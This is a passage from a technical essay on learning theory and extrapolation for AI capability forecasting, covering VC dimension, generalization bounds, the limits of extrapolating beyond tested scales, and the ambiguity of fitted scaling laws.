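labellings of n inputs, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For the threshold family this is n + 1. On 200 inputs it can produce 201 labellings, out of about 10⁶⁰ conceivable ones. The count grows only as a power of n, while the probability of the coincidence shrinks exponentially, so with enough tests the coincidence becomes negligible for all the rules together.

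If the VC dimension is infinite, learning fails for the reason given in the previous section. For any number of tests m, the family shatters some set of 2m inputs. Suppose D draws from that set with equal probabilities, and a coin toss decides the true label of each input. The tests cover at most half the set. Every labelling of the other half agrees with some rule that fits the results, so no method can beat guessing there, and the average error over the whole set is at least 25%. The interpolation argument is therefore sound for families of infinite VC dimension even when the new cases resemble the old ones, but for such cases it fails if the VC dimension is finite.

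The theorem also needs a technical condition on the family. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) gives a family with VC dimension 1 for which a method that always fits the data perfectly fails to learn. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) shows that, under an additional axiom of set theory, some other method succeeds in every such case. Thresholds and polynomials meet the condition, so the condition makes no practical difference to a forecaster.

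### Why counting parameters doesn't work

The number of adjustable parameters in a family is an unreliable measure of its complexity, though people often use it as one. The family of rules under which a capability is present at x whenever sin(ax) is positive has one parameter, a, just as the threshold family does, but its VC dimension is infinite.

The inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 can be labelled in any way by choosing a to be π times a whole number that ends in 1. The tens digit of that number is 0 if the first input should be "present" and 1 if it should be "absent". The hundreds digit sets the second input's label in the same way, and the thousands digit sets the third's. For "present, absent, absent" the number is 1101. The sine of 110.1π is positive, while the sines of 11.01π and 1.101π are negative, as required. A fourth input, 0.0001, needs one more digit. A single parameter can store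 any number of labels in this way, because it can have any number of digits.

The number of parameters can also overstate complexity. The earlier curve y = a + bx + cx, which splits progress between computation and methods, has three parameters but describes the same straight lines as y = a + bx.

VC dimension avoids both errors because it depends only on which labellings the family can produce. Whether the individual rules look simple therefore doesn't matter. A small family of strange curves gets the same guarantee as an equally small family of natural ones. Judea Pearl remarked in 1978 that the role of simplicity in arguments of this type was "only incidental" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*).

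### Numerical scores

Benchmarks usually give a score rather than a yes or no, and the corresponding measure for scores is the fat-shattering dimension. A family of curves shatters a set of inputs at margin γ if we can choose a level for each input so that, however we then label the inputs "high" or "low", some curve in the family is at least γ/2 above the level at every high input and at least γ/2 below it at every low input. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest set the family shatters at that margin.

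When scores run from 0 to 100, the family of curves that never fall shatters four inputs at a margin of 25, using the levels 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. The "high" value at each input is no greater than the "low" value at the next, so the curve never has to fall. Five inputs would need a range of 125 points, so the dimension at this margin is 4. At a margin of 10, it is 10. The dimension grows as the margin shrinks, but it is finite for every margin above zero.

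*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a family of bounded curves is learnable to within γ/2 of its best curve, in average absolute error, exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin wider than γ. For yes-or-no rules, this reduces to the VC theorem. The family of never-falling curves has finite dimension at every margin, so it is learnable to any accuracy, given enough randomly drawn systems. Yet in the running example this family put no upper limit on the forecast, a sign that learnability has little to do with inputs outside the sample.

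### Trading fit against complexity

A forecaster who chooses a very small family of rules gets a strong guarantee, but even the best rule in that family may forecast badly. The error of the chosen rule is the error of the best rule in the family plus the extra error from failing to find that rule. Enlarging the family tends to reduce the first part and increase the second.

Structural risk minimization, another idea of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, balances the two. Before seeing the data, the forecaster lists a sequence of families, such as lines, then quadratics, then cubics. The k-th family has VC dimension d_k and gets a positive weight w_k, and the weights add up to no more than 1. The forecaster then picks the rule, from any of the families, with the smallest value of

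measured error + c·√[(d_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / m],

where c is a constant. The second term is a penalty for complexity. It comes from giving each family a share w_k of the permitted failure probability δ, so that the bounds for all the families hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Let the rules be "above a polynomial of degree k", with w_k = 1/2^k, δ = 5% and, for illustration, c = 1. After 100 tests, the penalty is 24 percentage points for a straight line and 35 for a polynomial of degree five. The more complex curve has to reduce the measured error by more than 11 points to be worth choosing. After 10,000 tests, a reduction of just over one point is enough. With four results, as in the running example, the penalty for a straight line is 119 points. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate, even for systems just like the ones tested.

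In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel with the same main title as the 2023 paper, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that this justifies trading fit for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to make the trade, whether or not the truth is simple. This seems right, but the guarantee doesn't determine which sequence the forecaster should use. Straight lines in the contrived input z from the previous section have the same VC dimension as straight lines in x, so a forecaster who listed them first would incur the same penalty. The weights also express a preference held before seeing the data, much like prior probabilities.

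### The objection from large neural networks

Large neural networks seem to succeed without the guarantees that a limit on complexity provides. Zhao explains that for networks built from simple on-off units, the classical bound on VC dimension grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, so the resulting guarantee is informative only when there are at least about as many training examples as parameters. Many successful networks have far more parameters than examples.

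*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that counts against the idea that training only reaches a small and simple part of the family. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a standard set of images with random ones. The networks still learned to fit them almost perfectly, though the labels had no pattern to learn and the networks did badly on new images. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones, even when the experimenters switched off the usual methods of penalizing complexity.

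All of this is consistent with the theorem, because finite VC dimension is necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every distribution, and a network can do well on natural images without such a guarantee. But this leaves the network's success unexplained. Many researchers answer that training favours simple solutions among those that fit the data, for instance the smoothest. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of an individual solution, unlike VC dimension, has no proven connection to accuracy on new cases.

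Another reply is to replace the size of the family with the description length of the rule that training found. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives bounds that assign each rule h a probability P(h) before training, with a penalty that depends on ln(1/P(h)). An enormous family therefore doesn't weaken the bound if the chosen rule had a high prior probability. In effect, this is structural risk minimization with weights on individual rules.

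Such bounds can now give informative guarantees for large language systems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied systems with billions of parameters that learn from automatically checked answers, such as in mathematics and programming. They first trained a system normally, then transferred what it had learned to a copy of the original system through an update that could be described in very few bits. Under their formula, with 10,000 training prompts and many sampled answers to each, a 100-bit update lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and a 10,000-bit update lowers it by about 59. Their guarantees came within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The guarantees apply to the compressed systems, which kept 84–97% of the performance of the uncompressed ones.

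Other guarantees are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a system uses. For GPT-2 Small, it gives a ceiling of 14.84 bits on the prediction loss. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and random guessing would give 15.62. With a smaller calibration sample, the ceiling rose above the loss from random guessing.

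The debate matters less for capability forecasts than it might seem. Engineers can find out whether a finished network works on new images by testing it on some, with no theory needed. For a single fixed rule, 738 random tests are enough to measure the error to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, however complex the family of rules it came from, but capability forecasters can't test their forecasts this way.

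### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a forecaster fixes a family of rules with finite VC dimension in advance, draws enough independent cases from a distribution D, and picks the rule that fits them best. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's error on new cases from D is within ε of the lowest error of any rule in the family.

The guarantee is about average error, so if the most capable systems make up 3% of the catalogue, a rule with a 3% error could be wrong about every one of them. As Sterkenburg stresses, the 95% confidence describes the procedure before sampling. At least 95% of possible samples lead to a good rule, but this does not mean that the particular rule the evaluator gets has a 95% chance of being good.

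Engineers can use such guarantees for safety when they control the sampling. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) certify machines whose inner workings are unknown. They draw starting states at random from a safe region, observe where the machine goes next, and derive a bound on the share of states from which it will probably stay inside the region for another step. The method works for any distribution of starting states, as long as the share is measured under the same distribution the samples came from.

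The developer in the running example didn't draw its four systems at random. Even if we treat them as random draws from the systems built so far, the system at x = 6 has probability zero under that distribution, so a wrong prediction about it would add nothing to a rule's error.

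## Why a learnable family can still fail beyond the tested range

Suppose an evaluator tests 59 systems, drawn at random from everything developers have built so far. Their training scales run from 0 to 3, and none can complete a certain hacking task. The evaluator again allows only threshold rules, which form a learnable family. With 95% confidence, the rule "absent at every scale" is wrong about at most 5% of existing systems.

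The 59 results do not determine whether a system at scale 6 will have the capability. They are consistent with a threshold at 4, 5 or 100, or with no threshold at all. Testing 59 million systems up to scale 3 would not help, because all these rules predict the same results in that range.

If one system at scale 2.5 had completed the task, every threshold rule that fits the data would have its cut-off at or below 2.5 and would predict "present" at 6. Under threshold rules, one success therefore determines the forecast for all larger scales, but no number of failures can determine it. This is a problem for safety forecasts, because developers usually want to reason from a record in which the dangerous capability has not appeared.

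The VC dimension of a family of rules does not depend on whether rules that agree at small scales still agree at larger ones, so it can't be used to tell whether the family will fail beyond the tested range.

### The agreement condition

To forecast the height of a curve at an untested input x*, the forecaster needs a family F with a different property. For all f and g in F:

if f(x) = g(x) at every x in the tested range, then f(x*) = g(x*).

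This condition is the definition of identification, applied to evaluators who can test anywhere in the range and whose errors have the same distribution whichever curve is true. (If they can test only certain inputs, such as four generations of a system, the condition requires that curves that agree at those inputs also agree at x*.) Straight lines meet the condition, but threshold rules don't, because rules with cut-offs at 4 and 7 give the same answers up to 3 and different answers at 6.

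A family can also meet the agreement condition without being learnable. The family of all polynomials is not learnable, but no two different polynomials agree everywhere between 0 and 3. Unlimited testing throughout that range would therefore determine the polynomial's height at 6, although the forecaster could never say beforehand how many tests would be enough.

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures how badly a family violates the condition by the largest possible gap, within a distance δ of the tested range, between two curves that agree inside it. For straight lines, the gap is zero. If curves can rise or fall with a slope of at most L, the gap is 2Lδ, because one curve can rise at that rate while the other falls. For curves that never fall, the gap is infinite unless the scale has a maximum. Yet benchmark scores that never fall form a learnable family.

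When new cases come from a different distribution, the classical guarantees in learning theory assume a bound on some distance between the old distribution and the new one, according to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026). One such distance is the discrepancy, the largest change between the two distributions in how often any two rules in the family disagree. In the hacking example, the rules with cut-offs at 4 and 7 never disagree about the tested systems and always disagree about a system at scale 6. The discrepancy is therefore 1, the highest possible value, and the guarantee puts no limit on the forecast's error. Some newer methods assume nothing about the new distribution but may decline to make predictions about a whole set of new cases. After 59 failures, declining to predict would be the right response to a question about scale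 6.

It is easy to see that 6 lies beyond 3 on a single axis, but harder to tell whether a new system resembles the tested ones when they differ in architecture, data and training method. A forecaster can't always learn to recognise unfamiliar cases from examples. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that learning to do so can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and a family of VC dimension 1 contains a perfect detector.

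Tests inside the range can carry information about the curve outside it in one case, when random variation shifts the input rather than the score. Some systems of generation 3 then perform as if they belonged to generation 3.5, so the scatter of results at x = 3 includes heights of the curve beyond 3. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if such shifts can be arbitrarily large and the curve is smooth and always rising, the distribution of the data determines what happens at every input. In an experiment with air pollution data, they trained networks on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's readings to predict a second pollutant. Their method stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training data, while the predictions of ordinary regression scattered widely.

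Whether this helps a capability forecaster depends on where the variation comes from. A lucky training run might put a system half a generation ahead, which shifts the input, while a badly written benchmark task distorts the score. The record would show the curve at x = 6 directly only if it included a system three generations ahead of its peers.

### Small errors and Chebyshev polynomials

Real measurements contain errors, so we can forecast reliably only if curves that almost agree in the tested range also almost agree at the target. This is a stronger condition than requiring that curves which agree exactly in the range also agree at the target. For polynomials, we can calculate exactly how far apart two nearly matching curves can get at the target.

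Let u = (2x − 3)/3. This maps the tested range from 0 to 3 onto the interval from −1 to 1, and x = 6 becomes u = 3. The Chebyshev polynomials start with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = u, and each later one follows from

T_{k+1}(u) = 2u·T_k(u) − T_{k−1}(u).

Between −1 and 1, T_d oscillates between 1 and −1, reaching one or the other at d + 1 points. At every point outside that interval, T_d is at least as far from zero as any other polynomial of degree d or less that stays between −1 and 1 inside it. So if two polynomials of degree d or less differ by at most e throughout the tested range, they can differ by as much as T_d(3)·e at x = 6, but no more.

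To see why, divide the difference between the two polynomials by e and call the result p, so that p stays between −1 and 1 in the tested range. Suppose p were larger than T_d at u = 3. Shrink p by a constant factor until the two are equal there. The shrunken curve now stays strictly between −1 and 1 in the tested range, while T_d swings all the way from one to the other d times, so the curves must cross at least d times. Together with the meeting point at u = 3, that makes d + 1 points in common. Two polynomials of degree d or less can only have that many points in common if they are identical, but these are not, because only one of them reaches 1 inside the range. (If p is negative at u = 3, the same argument works for −p.)

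| Highest degree allowed | Error factor at x = 4 | Error factor at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lines) | 1.7 | 3 |
| 2 (quadratics) | 4.6 | 17 |
| 3 (cubics) | 13.5 | 99 |
| 5 (quintics) | 121.5 | 3,363 |

Each extra degree multiplies the possible error by about 3 at x = 4 and by nearly 6 at x = 6. In the running example, the curve y = 1.85 + 2.45x − 0.15x² comes close to the worst case for quadratics. It stays within 0.19 of the straight line between x = 0 and x = 3, but at x = 6 it is 2.85 below the line, which is 15 times that distance.

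With results at only four generations, the possible errors are slightly larger. The cubic through heights y₀, y₁, y₂ and y₃ gives the forecast

−10y₀ + 36y₁ − 45y₂ + 20y₃,

which equals 14 for the record in the example. An error of 0.1 in y₂, about 7% in minutes, moves this forecast by 4.5 steps, or a factor of about 23 in minutes. Errors of up to e in all four results can move it by 111e. Repeated measurements would reduce random errors, but only with the square root of their number, so offsetting an error factor 33 times that of a line takes roughly 1,100 times as many.

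Other families have similar factors. *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024) defines an "extrapolation condition number" for curves that are sums of multiples of chosen basis curves. It describes the worst case for a given tested range and target region, and the number of basis curves is one of the two main things it depends on.

The agreement condition also holds for some much larger families. A function is analytic if a power series reproduces it exactly near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and S-shaped logistic curves are all analytic. If two analytic curves agree on any interval, they agree along the whole axis. Curves that are only smooth can agree on an interval and still differ elsewhere. For example, subtracting 5.6·e^(−1/(x − 3)) from the straight line in the running example, only for x > 3, produces a curve with no corner or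 break. The new curve is identical to the line up to x = 3 but gives a forecast of about 10 instead of 14.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, worked out how accurately anyone can extend an analytic curve from imperfect measurements. They assume that the curve continues analytically, and stays below some known bound, inside an ellipse drawn around the tested range in the complex plane. The size of the ellipse is given by ρ, the sum of its two half-axes. If the measurements are accurate to within ε, the error at u shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to ε^α, where

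α = 1 − ln(u + √(u² − 1)) / ln ρ.

At the edge of the tested range α is 1, so measurements that are twice as accurate give a forecast that is twice as accurate. α falls to 0 where the ellipse meets the axis, and beyond that point the accuracy of the measurements no longer limits the forecast's error. The ellipse extends past x = 6 only if ρ is greater than 5.83. If ρ is 10, the ellipse extends to about x = 9 and α at x = 6 is 0.23, so halving the forecast's error there takes measurements about 19 times as accurate. If ρ is 34, the ellipse extends to x = 27 and α at x = 6 is one half, so measurements four times as accurate are enough.

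No other method can do substantially better. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within ε of zero throughout the tested range and then departs from zero as fast as their error bound allows. *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2019) derives the same exponent. The method that achieves it is a least-squares fit with a polynomial of deliberately low degree, at most half the square root of N for N + 1 evenly spaced results. Under this rule a line needs 5 results, a quadratic 17 and a cubic 37. The record in the running example, with its four results, is too short even for a line. (The rule is for a forecaster who knows only that the curve is analytic. Someone who knows that it is straight needs just two results.)

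The ellipse has to contain the target, so the forecaster must assume that the curve stays bounded and regular out to x = 6 and some way past it. Tests between 0 and 3 can't establish this assumption.

### Ranges from limits on shape and rate

Forecasters rarely know the formula for a capability curve, but they may be willing to assume limits on how fast it can rise or which way it can bend. These assumptions usually give a range of forecasts rather than a single number.

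A limit on the slope is the easiest to work with. The steepest permitted rise and fall from each result give a range of heights at the target, and only heights within every range are possible. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) use this construction in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*. If the slope in the running example can't exceed 3 in either direction, the time horizon changes by at most a factor of eight per generation. The height of 8 at x = 3 then allows anything from −1 to 17 at x = 6. The height of 6 at x = 2 allows −6 to 18, so it doesn't narrow the range. If the curve also never falls, the range is 8 to 17.

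The record rises by 2 between x = 2 and x = 3. A concave curve's slope never increases, so the curve can rise by at most 6 over the next three generations, to 14. A convex curve's slope never decreases, so the curve must rise by at least 6 over the same period.

| Limit on the curve | Range at x = 6 | Does it cross the threshold of 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 8 or more | Open |
| Slope from −3 to 3 | −1 to 17 | Open |
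| Never falls, slope at most 3 | 8 to 17 | Open |
| Never falls, concave | 8 to 14 | Open |
| Convex | 14 or more | Yes |
| Convex, slope at most 3 | 14 to 17 | Yes |

None of these limits guarantees that the system at x = 6 stays below the threshold. To conclude that it does, the forecaster would have to assume that average growth after x = 3 drops below 4/3 per generation, although it has been 2 throughout the record.

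The results also depend on the scale of the vertical axis. If "growth never slows down" refers to the logarithm of the time horizon, the height at x = 6 is at least 14. If it refers to minutes, each later generation adds at least as much as the last increase, which was 192 minutes, so the horizon at x = 6 is at least 256 + 3 × 192 = 832 minutes. That guarantees a height of only 9.7 on the logarithmic scale, which no longer settles whether the curve crosses the threshold.

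The four results can't determine which limit holds after x = 3. A straight line is both concave and convex, so the results fit the concave family, whose forecasts are never above 14, exactly as well as the convex family, whose forecasts are never below it. Other results could refute a limit. For example, heights of 2, 4, 7 and 8 rise by 2, then 3, then 1, which rules out both concave and convex curves if the measurements are exact. But a limit consistent with the results inside the tested range may still fail outside it. Noise makes a limit harder to test even inside the range. If each result has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the measured change in slope from one step to the next has a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is larger than the slope itself.

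In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) use the data to limit how the curve can behave outside the observed range. They assume that its slope, or some higher derivative, stays between the lowest and highest values seen inside that range. This gives upper and lower bounds on the curve that widen with distance from the range. With enough data, a forecaster can estimate these bounds accurately, but they are correct only if the assumption holds.

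Suppose the gently curved line is the true curve, and unlimited testing has revealed it exactly between 0 and 3. Its slope falls from 2.45 to 1.55 over that range. If the slope stays between those values, the height at x = 6 lies between 12.5 and 15.2, above the threshold. The true height is 11.15, below the threshold, because the slope keeps falling. Assuming instead that the second derivative stays within its observed range gives exactly 11.15, because the second derivative is constant. Both assumptions take their limits from the same data, and nothing in the data favors one over the other, so the forecaster needs some outside reason to trust a limit.

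A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a scoring rule that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. The rule always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, so the data contain no cases with the same facts and a different recommendation. They chose the new rule that does best in the worst case the range allows, and kept the old one wherever the range left the comparison open. If the true curve is in the family, the new rule can't do worse on average than the old one, apart from sampling error, and it falls short of the best possible rule by no more than the remaining uncertainty. When they set a low penalty for failing to prevent a violent crime, they could safely classify more people as low-risk, but with a high penalty their method kept the existing rule.

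### Neural networks outside their training range

Experiments with neural networks show that a forecast can depend heavily on assumptions that make no difference inside the tested range. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the sine curve between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. A degree-nine polynomial can be almost identical to the sine curve within the training range but diverge widely from it outside.

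When the network received x itself as input, its average error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside it. Outside the range, its predictions gradually levelled off instead of following the sine curve or the polynomial. When Aguilar and colleagues gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs, the error was 0.3% both inside and outside the range. With these inputs, every point in the new range resembles one the network has already seen, so the network interpolates instead of extrapolating. The same change reduced the error of TabPFN, a pretrained system for predicting from tables, from 226% to 0.1% without retraining.

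Aguilar and colleagues call such an assumption an identifiability bias, because it selects one continuation among many that fit the data equally well. It includes how the forecaster represents the inputs and outputs and which family of curves connects them. Supplying the right inputs isn't always enough. They also trained models on 1,881 planets orbiting close to their stars and used them to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of distance and stellar mass, the form that Kepler's third law implies, had an error of 3.8%. A network given the same logarithms had an error of 61%, because it didn't continue the straight line.

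They also prove a limit on what any analysis of data from inside the range can achieve. Suppose two candidate curves differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) in the tested range, and a forecaster has n results with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. Whatever method the forecaster uses to choose between the curves, for at least one of them the probability of choosing correctly when it is true is no more than

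Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This covers held-out testing, as long as the held-out results come from the same range.

In the running example, the straight line and the gently curved one differ by 0.15 at each tested generation. If σ is 1, one measurement per generation gives a ceiling of 56%, little better than chance. The ceiling rises to 84% with 45 measurements per generation and to 95% with about 120. The line that bends at x = 3 matches the straight line at every tested generation, so ε is zero and the ceiling stays at 50% for any number of measurements.

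Making the family smaller, the usual remedy in learning theory, doesn't remove this limit as long as both candidates remain in the family. Results from just outside the tested range can distinguish them. In the running example, the straight line reaches 10 at x = 4, while a line whose slope drops to 1 after x = 3 reaches 9. Eleven independent measurements at x = 4 would identify the right line with 95% probability, which a million measurements between 0 and 3 could not do. But measuring at x = 4 requires a system that nobody has built yet.

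Aguilar and colleagues tested this remedy by choosing between four ways of representing x for the sine curve. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data within the range, picked the right one in 244 of 300 attempts and a polynomial in the other 56. Checking each candidate on a narrow strip just outside the range picked the right one every time. Cross-validation failed because competing fits were nearly equal, even though the noise was low enough for the data to distinguish the candidates in principle. The theorem therefore doesn't explain these failures.

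In another experiment, with sine and cosine waves as inputs, the error inside the training range was lower when their frequency was off by 10% (0.004) than when it was correct (0.008). Outside the range, the error with the wrong frequency was about 30 times higher than with the correct one, though still less than half the error with no assumed frequency.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

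A developer may also want to predict what an existing system will do in circumstances where nobody has observed it. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system's past behaviour was consistent with one treatment having an expected advantage anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8 once a drug fixed patients' blood pressure at a high level.

This range is wide because nobody has observed some of the patients at the relevant blood pressure. In the old environment, 40% of patients had high blood pressure without the drug. Among them, treatment B always worked and treatment A worked half the time. Nobody knows how the other 60% would respond once the drug raised their blood pressure. The system may therefore expect B to work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients on the drug, and A for between 20% and 80%. B's advantage over A then ranges from 40 − 80 = −40 percentage points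 to 100 − 20 = 80. With the same success rates, if more than two thirds of patients had had high blood pressure in the old environment, B would have come out ahead even in the worst case, and observers could have ruled out A.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when their assumptions are weaker or observers know less about the new environment.

| What observers assume or know | Bounds on B's expected advantage |
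|---|---|
| Accurate expectations, known change to blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Expectations up to 0.1 away from the true probabilities | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The system pursues its own measure of health, met in at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but 90% of new patients have high blood pressure | −0.55 to 1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, with no further data | −1 to 1 |

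Small departures from the ideal assumptions widen the range only moderately. Not knowing how the new environment will differ matters more. If observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, they cannot rule out either treatment, however much past behaviour they have seen. Bellot and colleagues prove this for any such system and any choice, not just the medical example.

Data from more environments can narrow the range. If doctors ran a trial that raised the blood pressure of some of the remaining 60%, the system and its observers would learn how those patients respond to each treatment.

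## Near-equal fits within one small family: scaling laws

Scaling laws relate an AI system's performance to its size and training, and researchers have studied them more closely than most curves in AI forecasting. The standard law has only five adjustable numbers, and if two versions of it agree throughout a tested range, they agree everywhere. Unlimited data would therefore determine the forecast. But real records are short and noisy, and even in this small family, curves that fit the same record almost equally well can give very different forecasts.

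### The law and how researchers fit it

The law is

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

The loss, L, measures how badly a language system predicts text. At each step, the system gives some probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. L is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, measured in nats.

N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The amplitudes A and B set how much loss comes from limited parameters and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those two parts shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.3, for example, doubling N reduces the second term by 19%.

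Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOPs). To fit the law, a developer trains a series of small systems, varying N and D separately to distinguish their effects.

The usual fitting method, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, compares the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. Errors below about 0.1% count by their square and larger ones in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate. The average over all runs is the fitting error. A local optimizer then adjusts the five numbers until no small change reduces the fitting error. Because the optimizer can get stuck at a poor solution, the Chinchilla study started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations and kept the best result.

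### How the floor trades off against the other parameters

A simpler law with one input, L = E + A·C^(−α), is enough to show the problem. C is the amount of training computation. Suppose a developer has trained systems with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation, and consider two candidate laws:

| Computation | E = 1.7, A = 1.5, α = 0.15 | E = 1.5, A = 1.69, α = 0.123 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.200 | 3.190 |
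| 10 | 2.762 | 2.773 |
| 100 | 2.452 | 2.459 |
| 1,000 | 2.232 | 2.223 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.889 | 1.809 |

Within the tested range, the two laws' predicted losses never differ by more than half a percent. At a million units of computation they differ by 4%, but the laws differ much more in how much computation they require for a given loss. To reach a loss of 1.8, the first law requires about 55 times as much computation as the second. A loss of 1.7 would take about 34 million units under the second law, but no amount would be enough under the first.

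The laws agree in the tested range because their differences in amplitude and exponent almost cancel the difference in their floors. The second law's floor is 0.2 lower than the first's, but its other term, A·C^(−α), is 0.19 to 0.21 higher at each tested system. The gap in that term falls to 0.12 at a million units and eventually disappears, because the term shrinks to zero under both laws. The forecast for very large systems therefore depends mostly on the floor, and the tested systems are too far above it to determine it. A run with 10,000 units would help, since the laws differ by 1.6% there.

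A law without a floor is simpler but usually wrong. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws to the five smallest sizes of Pythia, a public series of language systems, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without a floor, the law underpredicted the loss of the 12-billion-parameter system by 0.50 nats. Adding a floor cut the average error on the held-out sizes from 22% to 6% for one version of the training data and from 22% to 10% for another.

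### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different statistical models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows how large the effect can be for scaling laws.

In the synthetic case, a law with a floor, one amplitude and one exponent was fitted to ten generated results with 2% noise, spread between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs. Two fits had errors within 1% of the lowest possible error and within 0.12% of each other. At 300 times the largest training run, these two fits implied a 74.6-fold difference in the computation needed for a given loss. Forecasts from all the fits within 1% of the lowest possible error ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

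Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this record to be ambiguous. The true curve switches from a steeper power law to a shallower one partway through the tested range, and it has no floor. The fitted law can't reproduce this bend, so fitting it to the data produces a floor that approximates the flattening. The true loss at the target, calculated from the formula that generated the data, is about 0.045, well below the entire range of near-optimal forecasts.

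They also examined four published datasets:

- 123 runs from the Chinchilla study
- 133 runs behind Meta's Llama 3
- 149 runs from researchers at Apple
- 81 runs from Delphi, an open suite of systems by the Marin project

For each dataset, they fitted the full five-parameter law from 3,125 starting points, close to the usual number. They then searched for the curves that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training run. The computation needed for a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 on one dataset and up to 146 on another. The true ranges may be wider, because the search could have missed more extreme curves.

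Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. If a standard fit's error is far above the minimum, many curves will fit better, and a better optimizer would rule most of them out. Adding starting points usually narrowed the range, but not reliably. On the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

Better optimization would not remove all the spread. On the dataset where the standard fit was only 2% above the minimum, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard fit still differed by a factor of 14 or more.

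A 2% difference in fitting error is stronger evidence when there are more runs. The fitting error is roughly the average size of the percentage errors. Suppose these errors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, for which average size is the natural measure of fit. Ten results then favour a curve with a 1% lower fitting error by odds of only 1.1 to 1, so the synthetic record can't separate its two fits. With 81 runs, a 2% difference gives odds of about 5 to 1, and a 180% difference would be overwhelming evidence. So where the standard fit's error was far above the minimum, the wide range reflects the optimizer more than the data.

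### How branch-and-bound search certifies a range

Local optimization can't guarantee the best fit, because a better one might lie in a region it didn't search. Mlodozeniec and Frei solve this with branch-and-bound search, which rules out whole regions of parameter values at once.

They first rewrite the law so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss for a tested system. For the law with one input, the new parameters are the floor, the height above the floor at the smallest run, and the fraction of that height that remains after each fixed step up in scale. A "box" is the set of curves whose parameters lie between given limits. The lowest predicted loss in the box for a tested system therefore comes from setting every parameter to its lower limit, and the highest comes from setting every parameter to its upper limit.

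In the example above, one box contains every curve that has a floor between 1.9 and 2.0, is between 1.4 and 1.5 above that floor at one unit of computation, and keeps between 0.75 and 0.8 of its height above the floor with each tenfold increase in computation. At 1,000 units, the lowest prediction in the box is 1.9 + 1.4 × 0.75³ = 2.49. If the observed loss was 2.23, every curve in the box misses it by at least 0.26. Adding these minimum misses over all the results gives a lower bound on the fitting error of every curve in the box.

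If this bound exceeds the fitting error of the best curve found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best curve by more than a chosen tolerance.

To find the highest forecast, the algorithm searches the boxes in order, starting with the one that allows the largest loss at the target. It discards boxes that can't fit the record well enough and splits those that are still uncertain. When the first box in the order contains only near-optimal curves, its largest prediction is an upper limit on every near-optimal forecast. The same search, starting with the box that allows the smallest loss, gives the lower limit.

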